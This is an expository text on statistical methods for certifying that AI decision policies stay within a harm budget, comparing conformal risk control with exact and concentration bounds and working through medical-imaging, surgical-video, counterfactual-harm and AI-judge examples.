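In the running example, a user with 500 calibration cases and a harm budget of 5% could set the caution level using conformal risk control, a normal approximation, the exact binomial bound or Hoeffding's inequality. Each rule allows a different number of calibration cases to end in harm, and that number determines how often an unlucky sample leads the user to deploy a policy that exceeds the budget.

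We can calculate these failure rates exactly from the Beta law. Suppose a rule leaves $m$ harmful cases among the $n$ in the calibration sample. If the cases are independent and no two have the same critical level, the expected harm at the chosen level has a Beta distribution with parameters $m+1$ and $n-m$, and

$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\hat\lambda) > \alpha\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le m\big).$$

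| Rule | Harmful cases allowed | Mean expected harm | Samples that lead to harm above 5% | Harm exceeded in 1 sample in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 24 | 4.99% | 47.1% | 6.7% |
| Normal approximation | 18 | 3.79% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Exact binomial bound | 16 | 3.39% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 5.5% even if no case is harmful, so the user has to hand over every case.

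If 1,000 offices used conformal risk control, about 471 would be over budget, but only about 50 would have a long-run rate of harm above 6.7%. The normal approximation is the only rule that misses its own target, with a failure probability of 8.6% instead of the requested 5%. The exact bound also satisfies the average guarantee in this example, since its mean expected harm is well below 5%.

The extra protection requires more handovers. To go from 24 harmful cases to 16, the system must hand over eight more harmful cases, along with the harmless cases that have similar confidence scores. That means another 40 of the 500 cases, or 8%, if one in five actions near the threshold is harmful, but only 16 if half are. A system therefore needs fewer extra handovers when its confidence scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones well.

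The last column of the table, the 95th percentile of the same Beta distribution, is also the exact upper bound that a user would report after seeing $m$ harmful cases. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form of the bound for language models that screen inputs for attacks. Harm there is a missed attack, so $n$ counts only the malicious examples. A calibration set of 1,000 inputs with 50 attacks therefore gives $n = 50$, which is too small to certify a miss rate of 5% even if the model catches every attack.

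### The smallest usable sample

The best result a user can hope for is a calibration sample with no harm at all. The table shows how many harmless cases each rule needs before it can accept a policy, with $\delta = 5\%$ where the rule uses a failure probability:

| Rule | Budget 5% | Budget 1% | Budget 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 99 | 999 |
| Exact binomial bound | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
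| Exact binomial bound, 20 candidates | 117 | 597 | 5,989 |
| Empirical-Bernstein bound | 174 | 862 | 8,609 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 600 | 14,979 | 1,497,867 |

The normal approximation has no minimum, because it gives a bound of 0 for any sample without harm.

The exact bound needs $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, or about $3/\alpha$ cases for $\delta = 5\%$. Hoeffding's inequality needs $\log(1/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$ cases, so a budget $\alpha$ ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. The empirical-Bernstein bound uses the variance of the calibration harms, which helps when most harms are alike. But its usual form adds $7\log(2/\delta)/(3(n-1))$ even when the observed variance is zero, and because of this term alone it needs almost three times as many cases as the exact bound.

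Conformal risk control needs only a third as many cases as the exact bound, but an average guarantee from such a small sample gives little protection to someone who calibrates only once. At the minimum sample size, the chosen policy exceeds the harm budget in about 37% of samples, and its expected harm is more than three times the budget in about 5% of samples. With 999 cases and a budget of 0.1%, for example, about one user in twenty would deploy a policy that does harm in more than 0.3% of cases.

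With twenty unordered candidates, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% failure probability by 20, which raises the minimum number of cases for a 5% budget from 59 to 117. The minimum almost exactly doubles because 5%/20 equals 5% squared. With 400 candidates it would be 176, about three times the original 59. Conformal risk control's minimum of 19 cases applies only to an ordered family. Suppose twenty unrelated policies each have an expected harm of 10%. Each has a 13.5% chance of doing no harm in 19 cases, so if their errors are independent, at least one passes in 94% of samples. Deploying a policy that passes would then cause an average harm of about 9.5% across all samples, above the 5% budget.

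These minimums are also optimistic for a fixed policy, because even a good policy usually does some harm. With a budget of 1%, a policy whose expected harm is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of causing no harm in 299 cases. For an 80% chance of passing the exact test, the user needs about 1,940 cases, of which up to 12 can be harmful.

### Severe cases in medical images

Sample sizes shrink quickly when the harm budget applies only to patients with a serious disease. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, study policies that read a medical image and recommend an action. They define harm as a harmful action for a severe case, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up, and limit

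$$R_H(\pi) = \mathbb{P}(\text{harmful action} \mid \text{severe case}).$$

Their method, HC-ROCP, starts from a trained classifier that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. For an image $x$, a policy picks the set of diagnoses $S$ that minimises

$$\rho(S) - \beta\,p(S \mid x) + \gamma\,p(\text{severe} \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the action for } S \text{ is harmful in severe cases}\}.$$

$\rho(S)$ is a cautious estimate of the loss from the best action for the set $S$, on a scale that clinicians specified. The setting $\beta$ rewards sets that probably contain the true diagnosis, and $\gamma$ penalises sets that lead to a harmful action, in proportion to the predicted probability that the patient is severely ill. With $\gamma = 0$, the method reduces to the earlier method ROCP.

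Varying the two settings produces hundreds or thousands of candidate policies with no natural order. The researchers split the calibration data into three equal parts. They use one part to construct the candidates, another to test whether the sets contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time, and the last to test $R_H$. With $M$ candidates and $G$ harm tests for each, every test gets a failure probability of

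$$\eta = \frac{5\%}{M(1+G)}.$$

A candidate policy is certified if it passes its tests for coverage and overall harm. Otherwise, its observed performance is reported without a guarantee. Claims about single diseases are also tested, and any claim that fails is rejected.

Li and Yu applied the method to chest radiographs, photographs of skin lesions and retinal images. The harm rates below are averages over ten random splits of the calibration data. The other rows refer to one split:

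| | Chest | Skin | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in severe cases, ROCP | 4.68% | 1.84% | 0% |
| Harmful actions in severe cases, HC-ROCP | 0.54% | 0.66% | 0% |
| Candidate policies | 2,394 | 336 | 126 |
| Severe cases available for the harm test | 366 | 344 | 65 |
| Harmless severe cases needed for a 5% budget | 242 | 199 | 180 |
| Harmless severe cases needed for a 1% budget | 1,233 | 1,015 | 918 |
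| Overall claim certified at 5% | yes | yes | no |
| Overall claim certified at 1% | no | no | no |

Lowering the rate of harm on chest radiographs raised the average loss from 0.391 to 1.181, mainly because avoiding "no action" for sick patients means more unnecessary treatment or testing for others. Always taking the safe action would have raised it to 2.935. When the researchers added referral to a specialist as a harmless action, the loss on one split fell from 1.080 to between 0.28 and 0.40, but at the lowest referral cost the policy referred every patient.

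On the same split, the selected chest policy took a harmful action in 0.50% of severe test cases, but its upper bound was 4.69%. In the harm test, 2 of the 366 severe cases received a harmful action. If this policy had been fixed in advance and tested only once, the exact bound would have been 1.7%. Correcting for 11,970 tests raised it to 4.69%. Even a single test could not have met a 1% budget, because with two harmful actions it would have needed 628 cases.

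Li and Yu also tried shortening the list of candidates before the test. With a single candidate and the same set of claims, the minimum number of harmless cases for a 1% budget falls from 1,233 to 459, which is still more than the 366 available. The shortlists of 50 or fewer candidates shown in the paper also left out the best policy, and the policy selected instead did harm in 4 of the 366 cases.

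### Zero errors in 42 cases

The skin-lesion policy took no harmful action in any of the 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, in the harm test. Li and Yu nevertheless refused to certify a harm rate of 5% for this disease. At the corrected failure probability of about 0.0037%, the upper bounds were:

| Bound | Upper limit on harm after 0 errors in 42 cases |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 21.6% |
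| Hoeffding | 34.8% |
| Empirical-Bernstein | 62.0% |

The exact bound is by far the best of these, but it is still more than four times the budget. A certificate would have required 199 harmless cases. This cancer appeared in about one in 40 calibration images, so the harm test would have needed roughly 8,000 images instead of 1,700.

The 42 cases would have been too few even if the researchers had tested only one policy. At a failure probability of 5%, a single test would have given a bound of 6.9%, because a bound of 5% requires at least 59 cases without an error. A policy that mishandles 5% of these patients has a 12% chance of making no error in 42 cases. The retinal policy made no errors in 65 severe cases, which would have been enough for a single test. Testing many candidates and claims raised its bound from 4.5% to 13.2%, so the researchers could not certify it.

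Conformal risk control would accept the claim about squamous-cell carcinoma, because $(0+1)/(42+1)$ is 2.3%. Li and Yu use the same criterion for overall harm, but they only describe a policy that meets it and do not certify it. They are right, because the average guarantee doesn't apply to a policy chosen, as theirs was, from an unordered family. The add-one estimate overstates harm on average for a policy fixed in advance, but it can understate the harm of one chosen because it did well.

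The certified claim about all severe skin cases gives little reassurance about squamous-cell carcinoma. This disease made up 12% of severe cases, so a policy could send about 40% of these patients to routine follow-up and still have an overall rate of 5%. The disease-specific claim was therefore necessary, but the researchers had enough data to make one only for melanoma, where 302 cases gave a bound of 4.88%.

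### Certificates for training with an imperfect checker

Certificates can also be too weak to be useful when there are many cases but the permitted error rate is low. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn from an automatic checker, which marks each answer as right or wrong. Training pushes the model towards the answers marked right, so a mistake by the checker pushes the model in the wrong direction.

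The researchers therefore add a policy that accepts an update, rejects it, or asks a second checker. Harm is an accepted update in the wrong direction, and at most a share $\rho$ of accepted updates may be harmful. For each proposed update, let $b$ be 1 if the policy accepts it and $h$ be 1 if it is also harmful. The limit holds if the mean of $h - \rho b$ is at most zero, so the policy passes when

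$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - \rho\,b_i) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(3|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{2n}} \le 0,$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of candidate policies. The 3 allows for separate bounds on harm, on the share of updates accepted and on the use of the second checker. All updates draw on one budget for second checks, so a decision can depend on earlier ones. The exact binomial bound doesn't allow for that, and the researchers use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that does.

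In the paper's main experiment, with $\rho = 8\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the policy accepted 41% of updates, and 7.0% of those were harmful. These figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. If none of the accepted updates had been harmful, the first term would be $-0.08 \times 0.4125 = -0.033$, and a single candidate would need 1,880 proposed updates to pass. At the reported rate of harm, the first term is about $-0.004$, and the policy would need about 113,000. The paper lists 512 calibration questions, so each question would have to yield more than 200 proposed updates.

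If each question supplied one proposed update, the margin alone would be 6.3 percentage points. Even a policy that accepted 41% of updates, none of them harmful, could then pass only if the limit were at least 15.3%. At the reported rate of harm, the limit would have to be at least 22.3%. Such a bound would be close to vacuous, meaning that it would rule out almost nothing of interest, because only 9% of updates were harmful when the system accepted all of them. Hu and colleagues report that the policy met every constraint in 58 of 60 runs at the 8% limit, so it may work well in practice, but 512 cases are too few to certify it with the formula.

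The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for the same kind of training at the billion-parameter scale. These bounds concern how well a trained model performs on new data from the same source as its training data, not which updates are safe to accept.

### One deployment or many

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) compares average and high-probability guarantees on a system that analyzes video of gallbladder operations. Before the surgeon places the first clip, the system either confirms that the anatomy is clearly exposed or prompts the surgeon to check again. Three experts rated each video, and a confirmation is false if most of them judged the exposure inadequate.

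The researchers set a limit of 10% on nine rates: false confirmations among all inadequate videos, among *disputed* ones (which one of the three experts considered adequate), and in six groups defined by country or equipment vendor, as well as confirmations that came too early. To imitate many hospitals, they recalibrated the system on 1,000 resamples of 700 videos and treated the original 700 as the population. This illustrates the difference between the guarantees but isn't independent evidence that they hold. With $\delta = 10\%$, the results for their main model were:

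| Guarantee | Calibrations that broke some limit | Adequate videos confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all inadequate videos together | 100% | 33.7% |
| High-probability, all inadequate videos together | 100% | 32.5% |
| Average, each rate separately | 31.8% | 17.8% |
| High-probability, each rate separately | 1.6% | 12.7% |

A high-probability guarantee on the overall rate didn't help with the disputed videos, because the errors were concentrated there. Separate limits removed most of the problem. But when these limits were guaranteed only on average, nearly a third of the calibrated systems broke at least one, and a hospital cannot know whether its system is one of them. With another model, 19% of systems broke at least one limit under average guarantees, compared with 0.2% under high-probability ones.

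The stronger guarantee had little effect on the system for the overall rate but restricted it heavily for the separate ones, mostly because of sample size. Among 495 inadequate videos, the average guarantee allows 48 false confirmations and the high-probability one allows 40, a sixth fewer. Among 135 disputed videos, the allowance falls by a third, from 12 to 8. If a group is too small, the system can't confirm anything. At $\delta = 10\%$, the exact bound needs at least 22 cases for a 10% limit, 45 for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. Another public dataset has only 20 disputed videos in its development set, so a system calibrated on it with a 10% limit for that group would never confirm anything.

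On 300 separate test videos, the main model confirmed 11 of 62 adequate videos in time under separate average guarantees and 6 under high-probability ones. In both cases it falsely confirmed 2 of 39 disputed videos. The other model falsely confirmed 6 disputed videos under average guarantees, which is over the limit, and 3 under high-probability ones. These counts are small but agree with the resampling results. With so few timely confirmations, neither version seems very useful to surgeons yet.

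Someone who calibrates once and depends on the result should generally use the exact bound if harm is 0 or 1 and the cases are independent. This includes a company that calibrates one system and installs it everywhere, since every installation relies on the same calibration sample. The exact bound gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control, sometimes with the same threshold. In Feng and colleagues' phone-agent experiment, conformal risk control allowed 52 harmful steps among 1,075, but the chosen threshold let through only 26. The exact bound at $\delta = 5\%$ would have allowed 41, so the same threshold meets it too. However, the steps were not independent, so the developers would need to calibrate on whole episodes before relying on this bound.

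An average guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates separately at many sites and cares about total harm. If it needs *every* site to be within budget, it has to use a smaller $\delta$ than a single user would. With 1,000 sites and $\delta = 5\%$ at each, up to 50 could be over budget on average. To keep the chance that any site is over budget below 5%, the organisation has to divide $\delta$ by 1,000. For a 5% budget, each site then needs at least 194 harmless cases instead of 59, and with 500 cases it may allow 7 harmful ones instead of 16.

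Even the high-probability guarantee doesn't mean that a particular certified policy has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how good the candidates were. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies a system that restores industrial images, makes a similar point about individual images and describes its guarantee as a statement about repeated sampling.

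## When harm is never directly observed

Every bound so far assumes that the user knows the harm in each calibration case. But if harm means that a treatment left someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, it depends on an outcome that never happened. Similarly, if an AI judge scores the cases, the calibration sample contains the judge's scores, not the harm itself.

### One outcome for each person

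Statisticians describe counterfactual harm with *potential outcomes*. Each person has one outcome with treatment, $Y(1)$, and one without it, $Y(0)$. If each outcome is either good (1) or bad (0), there are four kinds of people. Some do well either way, some do badly either way, some do well only with treatment, and some do well only without it. Treatment harms the last group, who have $Y(0) = 1$ and $Y(1) = 0$.

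Nobody sees the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. If a treated patient does badly, the treatment may have harmed them, or they might have done badly without it.

A randomised experiment solves part of this problem. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, the success rate among treated people estimates what the rate would be if everyone were treated, and likewise for untreated people. But the experiment doesn't show how each person's outcome with treatment compares with their outcome without it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half of the users shown each version click. The new version may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop. A larger test would measure the two rates more precisely but could not distinguish between these explanations.

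### Bounds from two success rates

The two success rates do limit how many people a treatment can harm. Let $p_1$ be the success rate with treatment, $p_0$ the rate without it, and $h$ the share of people whom treatment harms. These people do well without treatment, so $h \le p_0$. They do badly with it, so $h \le 1-p_1$. Treatment also lowers the success rate by $h$ minus the share of people it helps, so $h$ is at least $p_0 - p_1$. Together,

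$$\max\{0,\; p_0-p_1\} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\; 1-p_1\}.$$

In the conspiracy-belief experiment that Jin and Egami analyse, 27.4% of treated people and 10.0% of untreated people had a good outcome. The harmed share is therefore between 0 and 10%. The table shows the populations at the two extremes, which would produce the same data:

| | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Do well either way | 10.0% | 0% |
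| Helped by treatment | 17.4% | 27.4% |
| Harmed by treatment | 0% | 10.0% |
| Do badly either way | 72.6% | 62.6% |

Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that the data are compatible with every value between them. The width of the interval is the smallest of $p_0$, $1-p_0$, $p_1$ and $1-p_1$. The data therefore determine the harmed share only if everyone has the same outcome with treatment or everyone has the same outcome without it. For example, treatment can't harm anyone if everyone has a good outcome with it, and it can't help anyone if everyone has a bad outcome with it.

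*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) concludes from this that when the data pin down a positive harm rate, a doctor who knows which treatment a patient would have chosen could decide with confidence. If we group patients by that choice, treatment in each group either cannot harm anyone or cannot help anyone.

Recorded characteristics can narrow the interval. Suppose the success rate is 50% with treatment and 50% without it, so the harmed share could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Suppose also that a recorded characteristic divides people into two groups of equal size. Treatment lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% in the first group and raises it from 20% to 40% in the second. The harmed share is then between 20% and 40% in the first group and between 0 and 20% in the second, which averages to between 10% and 30% overall. Kallus applies the bounds at every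 value $x$ of the recorded characteristics and averages the results.

An assumption about how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are related can also narrow the interval. A 2023 method by Haoxuan Li and colleagues assumes that people who do well without treatment are at least as likely as others to do well with it. This lowers the upper bound to $p_0(1-p_1)$, or 7.3% in the conspiracy experiment. The assumption is plausible for many treatments, but no data can test it.

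Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study treatment over several steps and assume a specific correlation between the outcomes with and without treatment. The assumed correlation strongly affects the harm rate. If treatment improves a normally distributed outcome by 1 on average, and the standard deviation is 2 with or without treatment, their formula gives a harm rate of 13% at a correlation of 0.9, 36% at 0 and 40% at −1. They recommend trying a range of correlations. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) also allows different restrictions on how the two outcomes are paired, and extends the problem to more than two treatments.

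### Testing whether treatment would harm someone

Jin and Egami's method, Conformal Policy Learning, makes no assumption about the pairing. It limits the probability that the policy treats a person whom treatment harms:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y(0)=1,\; Y(1)=0,\; \text{policy treats}\big) \le \alpha.$$

This is an average guarantee. The method gets it by testing, for each new person, the hypothesis that treatment would harm them.

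Such a test would normally compare the new person with people known to have been harmed, but nobody can identify those people. The method uses a substitute. In an experiment that treats half of the participants at random, it works like this:

1. On separate training data, fit models that predict the success rate with treatment, $\hat\mu_1(x)$, and without it, $\hat\mu_0(x)$. Give each person the score

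$$s(x) = -\,\frac{\hat\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_0(x)}{\min\{\hat\mu_0(x),\;1-\hat\mu_1(x)\}},$$

which is lowest for people who stand to gain the most relative to the possible harm.

2. Mark every calibration case in which treatment *might* be harmful. These are the treated people who did badly and the untreated people who did well. This mark is the proxy label.
3. Keep only some of the calibration cases. If $1-\hat\mu_1(x) \le \hat\mu_0(x)$, keep people with characteristics $x$ who were treated. Otherwise, keep those who were not. Jin and Egami call this selective calibration.
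4. For a new person with characteristics $x$, compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{kept and marked people with a score of at most } s(x)\}}{1 + m},$$

where $m$ is the number of people kept.

5. Treat the person if $p \le \alpha$ and the models predict a benefit.

With 500 calibration cases, the method keeps about 250. For a budget of 5%, it treats a new person if at most 11 marked people have scores as low as theirs, since $12/251$ is 4.8% and $13/251$ is 5.2%. This is equivalent to conformal risk control with the marks in place of harm.

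The conspiracy experiment shows why selective calibration is needed. If the method ignored what is known about each participant, it would mark 72.6% of treated people and 10.0% of untreated people. Calibrating on equal numbers of both would put the share of people whom treatment might harm at 41%. Using only untreated people gives 10%, the sharp upper bound. The best group can differ between kinds of people, so the method chooses it separately for each $x$.

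The choice doesn't bias the sample. Random assignment put half of each kind of person in treatment, and step 3 keeps either the treated or the untreated half of each kind, so the people kept have the same mix of characteristics as the population. The new person is therefore exchangeable with them.

The guarantee follows from comparing the real test with an ideal one that we could run if we knew which of these $m+1$ people treatment would harm. The ideal test sorts those people by score and treats one of them only if they are among the first $\alpha(m+1)$ on the list. The new person is equally likely to be any of the $m+1$, so the probability that the ideal test treats them *and* treatment harms them is at most $\alpha$. The real test counts marked people instead, and these include everyone kept whom treatment would harm. Its p-value for a person whom treatment would harm is therefore at least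 as large as the ideal test's, so it treats such people no more often than the ideal test does.

The guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the models are inaccurate. If the models converge to the true success rates, the policy's average outcome approaches the best average outcome of any policy that stays within budget under *every* possible pairing. If people in the experiment had different known probabilities of treatment, weights correct for this, and the finite-sample guarantee still holds.

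### When nobody randomised the treatment

Hospital records show what happened to patients after their doctors chose a treatment. To learn anything about harm from these records, Jin and Egami assume that treatment was as good as random among patients with similar recorded characteristics, an assumption the records can't confirm.

Even if the assumption is true, the weights come from a fitted model of the doctors' choices, so the guarantee holds only asymptotically. The guarantee is also *doubly robust*, which means that the harm rate ends up within budget if either the model of treatment choices or the models of outcomes converge to the truth.

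This works because the method adjusts the weights after estimating them. Among the people the policy would treat, it makes the weighted average of predicted possible harm in the calibration sample match the average in the full data. If the model of treatment choices is right, the weights were already correct and the adjustment changes little. If the outcome models are right instead, matching their predictions also matches the true upper bound on harm, even though the weights are wrong for individual patients.

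If both models converge to the truth as the number of cases $n$ grows, with errors that shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, the excess harm shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 cases, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, before multiplying by constants that the user doesn't know.

Jin and Egami tested the method in simulations with 500 to 2,000 cases and a budget of 10%. Averaged over 200 runs, its harm rate stayed close to the budget, whether or not the models had the right form. Three other methods far exceeded it: a decision tree that maximises the average outcome, a rule that uses the estimated upper bound without calibrating it, and the 2023 method by Haoxuan Li and colleagues. Jin and Egami paired the outcomes in the most harmful way the success rates allow. This is a fair test of a guarantee that should hold for any pairing, but it violates the assumption behind the 2023 method,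 which would do better under a less harmful pairing.

In simulated records without randomisation, the harm rate stayed within a budget of 5% when at least one of the two kinds of model had the right form. When both were wrong, the rate could exceed the budget by a moderate amount.

### Conspiracy beliefs

In the conspiracy experiment, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. ChatGPT then tried to talk some of them out of the belief and had a neutral conversation with the others. The original study found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

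Jin and Egami count a final rating below 50 as a good outcome. Treatment therefore harms someone who would have ended below 50 after a neutral conversation but doesn't after a persuasive one. They set a budget of 2.5% and compared policies on 667 participants who had played no part in training or calibration:

| Policy | People treated | Estimated upper bound on harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
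| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal Policy Learning, for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal Policy Learning, for the most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

Knowing the participants' characteristics reduces the upper bound on the expected harm of treating everybody from 10% to 3.9%. The first version of the method then leaves out 62 people to get within budget, which lowers the rate of good outcomes by 2 percentage points. The policy mainly treats people who started with a firm belief. These people have the most to gain, and few of them would have ended below 50 without treatment.

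The estimates are not very precise. The 3.9% estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, so treating everybody may be within budget even in the worst case. The cutoff also misses some harm. If the conversation moved someone's belief from 60 to 90, that person would not count as harmed.

### Bad outcomes among the treated

*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Ek and Zachariah, 2025) avoids the problem of the missing outcome by defining harm differently. Its *treatment risk* is the share of treated people who have a bad outcome. The paper is concerned with treatments that have serious side effects, such as aggressive cancer treatment, where a patient who doesn't recover has suffered the side effects without benefit.

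Treatment risk can be high even when the treatment does a lot of good. In one example, patients are between 30 and 80 years old, and 80% of them have a bad outcome without treatment. With treatment, the probability of a bad outcome rises steadily with age, from 0% to 50%, so treatment makes a bad outcome less likely at every age. But if ages are evenly spread and the limit on treatment risk is 10%, the policy can treat patients only up to age 50. Bad outcomes then affect 52% of all patients, compared with 25% if everybody were treated. A limit this strict makes sense only if the side effects of treatment are bad enough to justify the additional bad outcomes.

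The outcomes of treated people are on record, but hidden factors may have influenced who received treatment. Healthier patients may have been more likely to get it, for instance, which would make it look safer than it is. Ek and Zachariah let the user specify a number $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the estimated odds of treatment could be wrong. A treated patient with an estimated treatment probability $\hat e$ then gets the weight

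$$1 + \Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\hat e} - 1\Big),$$

which is the largest weight compatible with $\Gamma$. If $\hat e$ is 50%, a bad outcome counts twice at $\Gamma = 1$ and three times at $\Gamma = 2$. The weighted average is an upper bound on treatment risk for any hidden factor within this limit.

The method uses one part of the data to learn a policy for each of many tolerances. It uses another part to compute an upper confidence bound on each policy's weighted risk, using the binomial-based bound for graded harm from Learn then Test. It moves from stricter to looser tolerances while these bounds stay below the limit $\tau$, then chooses the tolerance that gives the fewest bad outcomes overall. The treatment risk of the chosen policy is at most $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $\Gamma$ is large enough.

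Ek and Zachariah's proof treats the average risk on the training data as an unbiased estimate of the learned policy's risk, but this estimate is biased because the policy was chosen to do well on those data. The proof also assumes that the policy for tolerance $\tau$ reaches its limit exactly. Neither step is necessary for a finite list of tolerances, because the method is a form of fixed-sequence testing, which gives the same guarantee.

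In a simulation with 1,000 cases in each part, a hidden factor changed the odds of treatment by up to a factor of 2. The method failed to control the risk at $\Gamma = 1$ but succeeded at $\Gamma = 2$. Users with real data don't know the right value, so Ek and Zachariah suggest removing each recorded characteristic in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In data on 4,218 schoolchildren, the two most influential characteristics pointed to a $\Gamma$ between 1.5 and 1.7. This comparison is a useful guide, but a hidden factor could matter more than any recorded one.

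### Short lists that leave out the right answer

Some systems help experts by narrowing down the possible answers. A skin-disease tool, for example, might require a doctor to choose from three diagnoses. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that the restriction can harm a patient whose doctor would have made the right diagnosis alone but makes a wrong one with the tool.

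One method for tools that give experts a list of possible answers assumes that removing wrong answers from the list never causes an expert to miss the right one. Under this assumption, called counterfactual monotonicity, the tool does harm exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the right answer is missing from the list. The user can check both conditions without deploying the tool, using a sample of cases with known answers in which experts worked alone. Longer lists never add harm, so the user can set their length with conformal risk control.

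No experiment can test this assumption, because nobody can answer the same question for the first time twice. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker one, interventional monotonicity, which says only that shorter lists containing the right answer don't lower experts' *average* success rate. An experiment that randomly assigns lists of different lengths can test that. Harm is then at least

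$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right alone, answer missing})$$

and at most

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right alone, answer missing}) + \mathbb{P}(\text{wrong alone, answer on the list}).$$

The second term covers cases in which the correct answer is on the list, but an expert who would have been right without the list picks something else. These cases can't outnumber the errors experts make with the list, and by assumption, experts make no more errors with the list than without it.

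The resulting interval is often too wide to be useful. In one of the paper's tasks, labelling noisy photographs, simulated experts working alone are wrong 22.9% of the time. The most accurate classifier's first choice is wrong 15.4% of the time, so for at least 7.5% of all photographs, the expert alone is wrong but even a one-label list contains the right answer. Longer lists cannot lower this share, so no list length can guarantee a harm rate below 7.5% with this classifier under the weaker assumption. The upper bound on harm is 22.9% even for a list of all 16 labels, which has no effect on the expert.

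The main experiments therefore use the stronger assumption. Across five classifiers, every list that left out any labels did some harm. A 1% limit on harm ruled out the list length that gave the highest accuracy, so a user would have to give up some accuracy to meet the limit. In the second dataset, 194,407 answers from people using the lists confirm this trade-off. But the researchers calculated harm from the formula that the assumption implies, so the experiments can't show whether the formula is right.

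### When an AI judge scores the harm

Conformal Policy Learning can use marks in place of harm because it constructs them pessimistically, so that every harmed person it keeps has a mark. An AI judge that reads a system's outputs can miss harm, so it doesn't provide the same assurance.

In the running example, suppose the system's true expected harm is 7%, against a budget of 5%, and the judge catches 60% of harmful actions with no false alarms. The harm rate then appears to be 4.2%. With 500 calibration cases, the exact binomial test wrongly passes this system about 16% of the time. With 5,000 cases, it does so about 85% of the time. More data makes a wrong pass more likely because the measured rate settles closer to 4.2%, which is under the budget.

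Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge's errors. They use a small sample that people have labelled to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless ones it flags. If expected harm is exactly $\alpha$, the judge flags a share

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

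of outputs. The system passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than this in a large sample. For the 60% judge above, $\alpha'$ is 3%, so the system with an apparent harm rate of 4.2% would fail.

The test also needs a margin for the uncertainty in the estimated rates. With $n_J$ outputs labelled by the judge, and $n_1$ harmful and $n_0$ harmless ones labelled by people, the threshold is

$$\alpha' - z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

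Suppose people label 500 outputs and find 25 harmful. The judge flags 80% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, and then labels another 10,000 outputs. At a budget of 5%, $\alpha'$ is 5.9% and the threshold is 4.6%. The resulting estimate of harm has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, no better than using the 500 human labels alone. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. If that rate were 0.5%, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points. The paper likewise finds that a judge improves on human labels only if it is accurate enough.

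The paper describes its error control as finite-sample, but the threshold uses a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate when people have found only 25 harmful outputs. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both samples. A user who picks the policy with the best judge scores will tend to get one whose harm the judge misses, so the human-labelled sample should come from the chosen policy.

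### Checking the judges with other judges

StepCOPS, the method for choosing among 24 language-model policies, certifies a floor that at most 10% of a jury's scores fall below. The floor applies to true quality only if the jury's scores are no higher than true quality in this part of the distribution. Shihab and colleagues also show that a weaker guarantee holds if this condition is only approximately met. If the jury overrates at most 5% of answers by more than 10 points, a certified floor of 62.4 means that at most 15% of answers have a true quality below 52.4.

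Among other checks on their jury of three language models, Shihab and colleagues had the policy scored by two other models that had no part in choosing it. The policy's 10% quantile was 63.8 on these models' scores and 65.1 on the jury's. The floor was below this quantile in 94.8% of trials using the two models' scores and 96.4% using the jury's. So the result doesn't depend much on the particular judges. But the researchers say that agreement between judges is not evidence of human safety, because language models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data.

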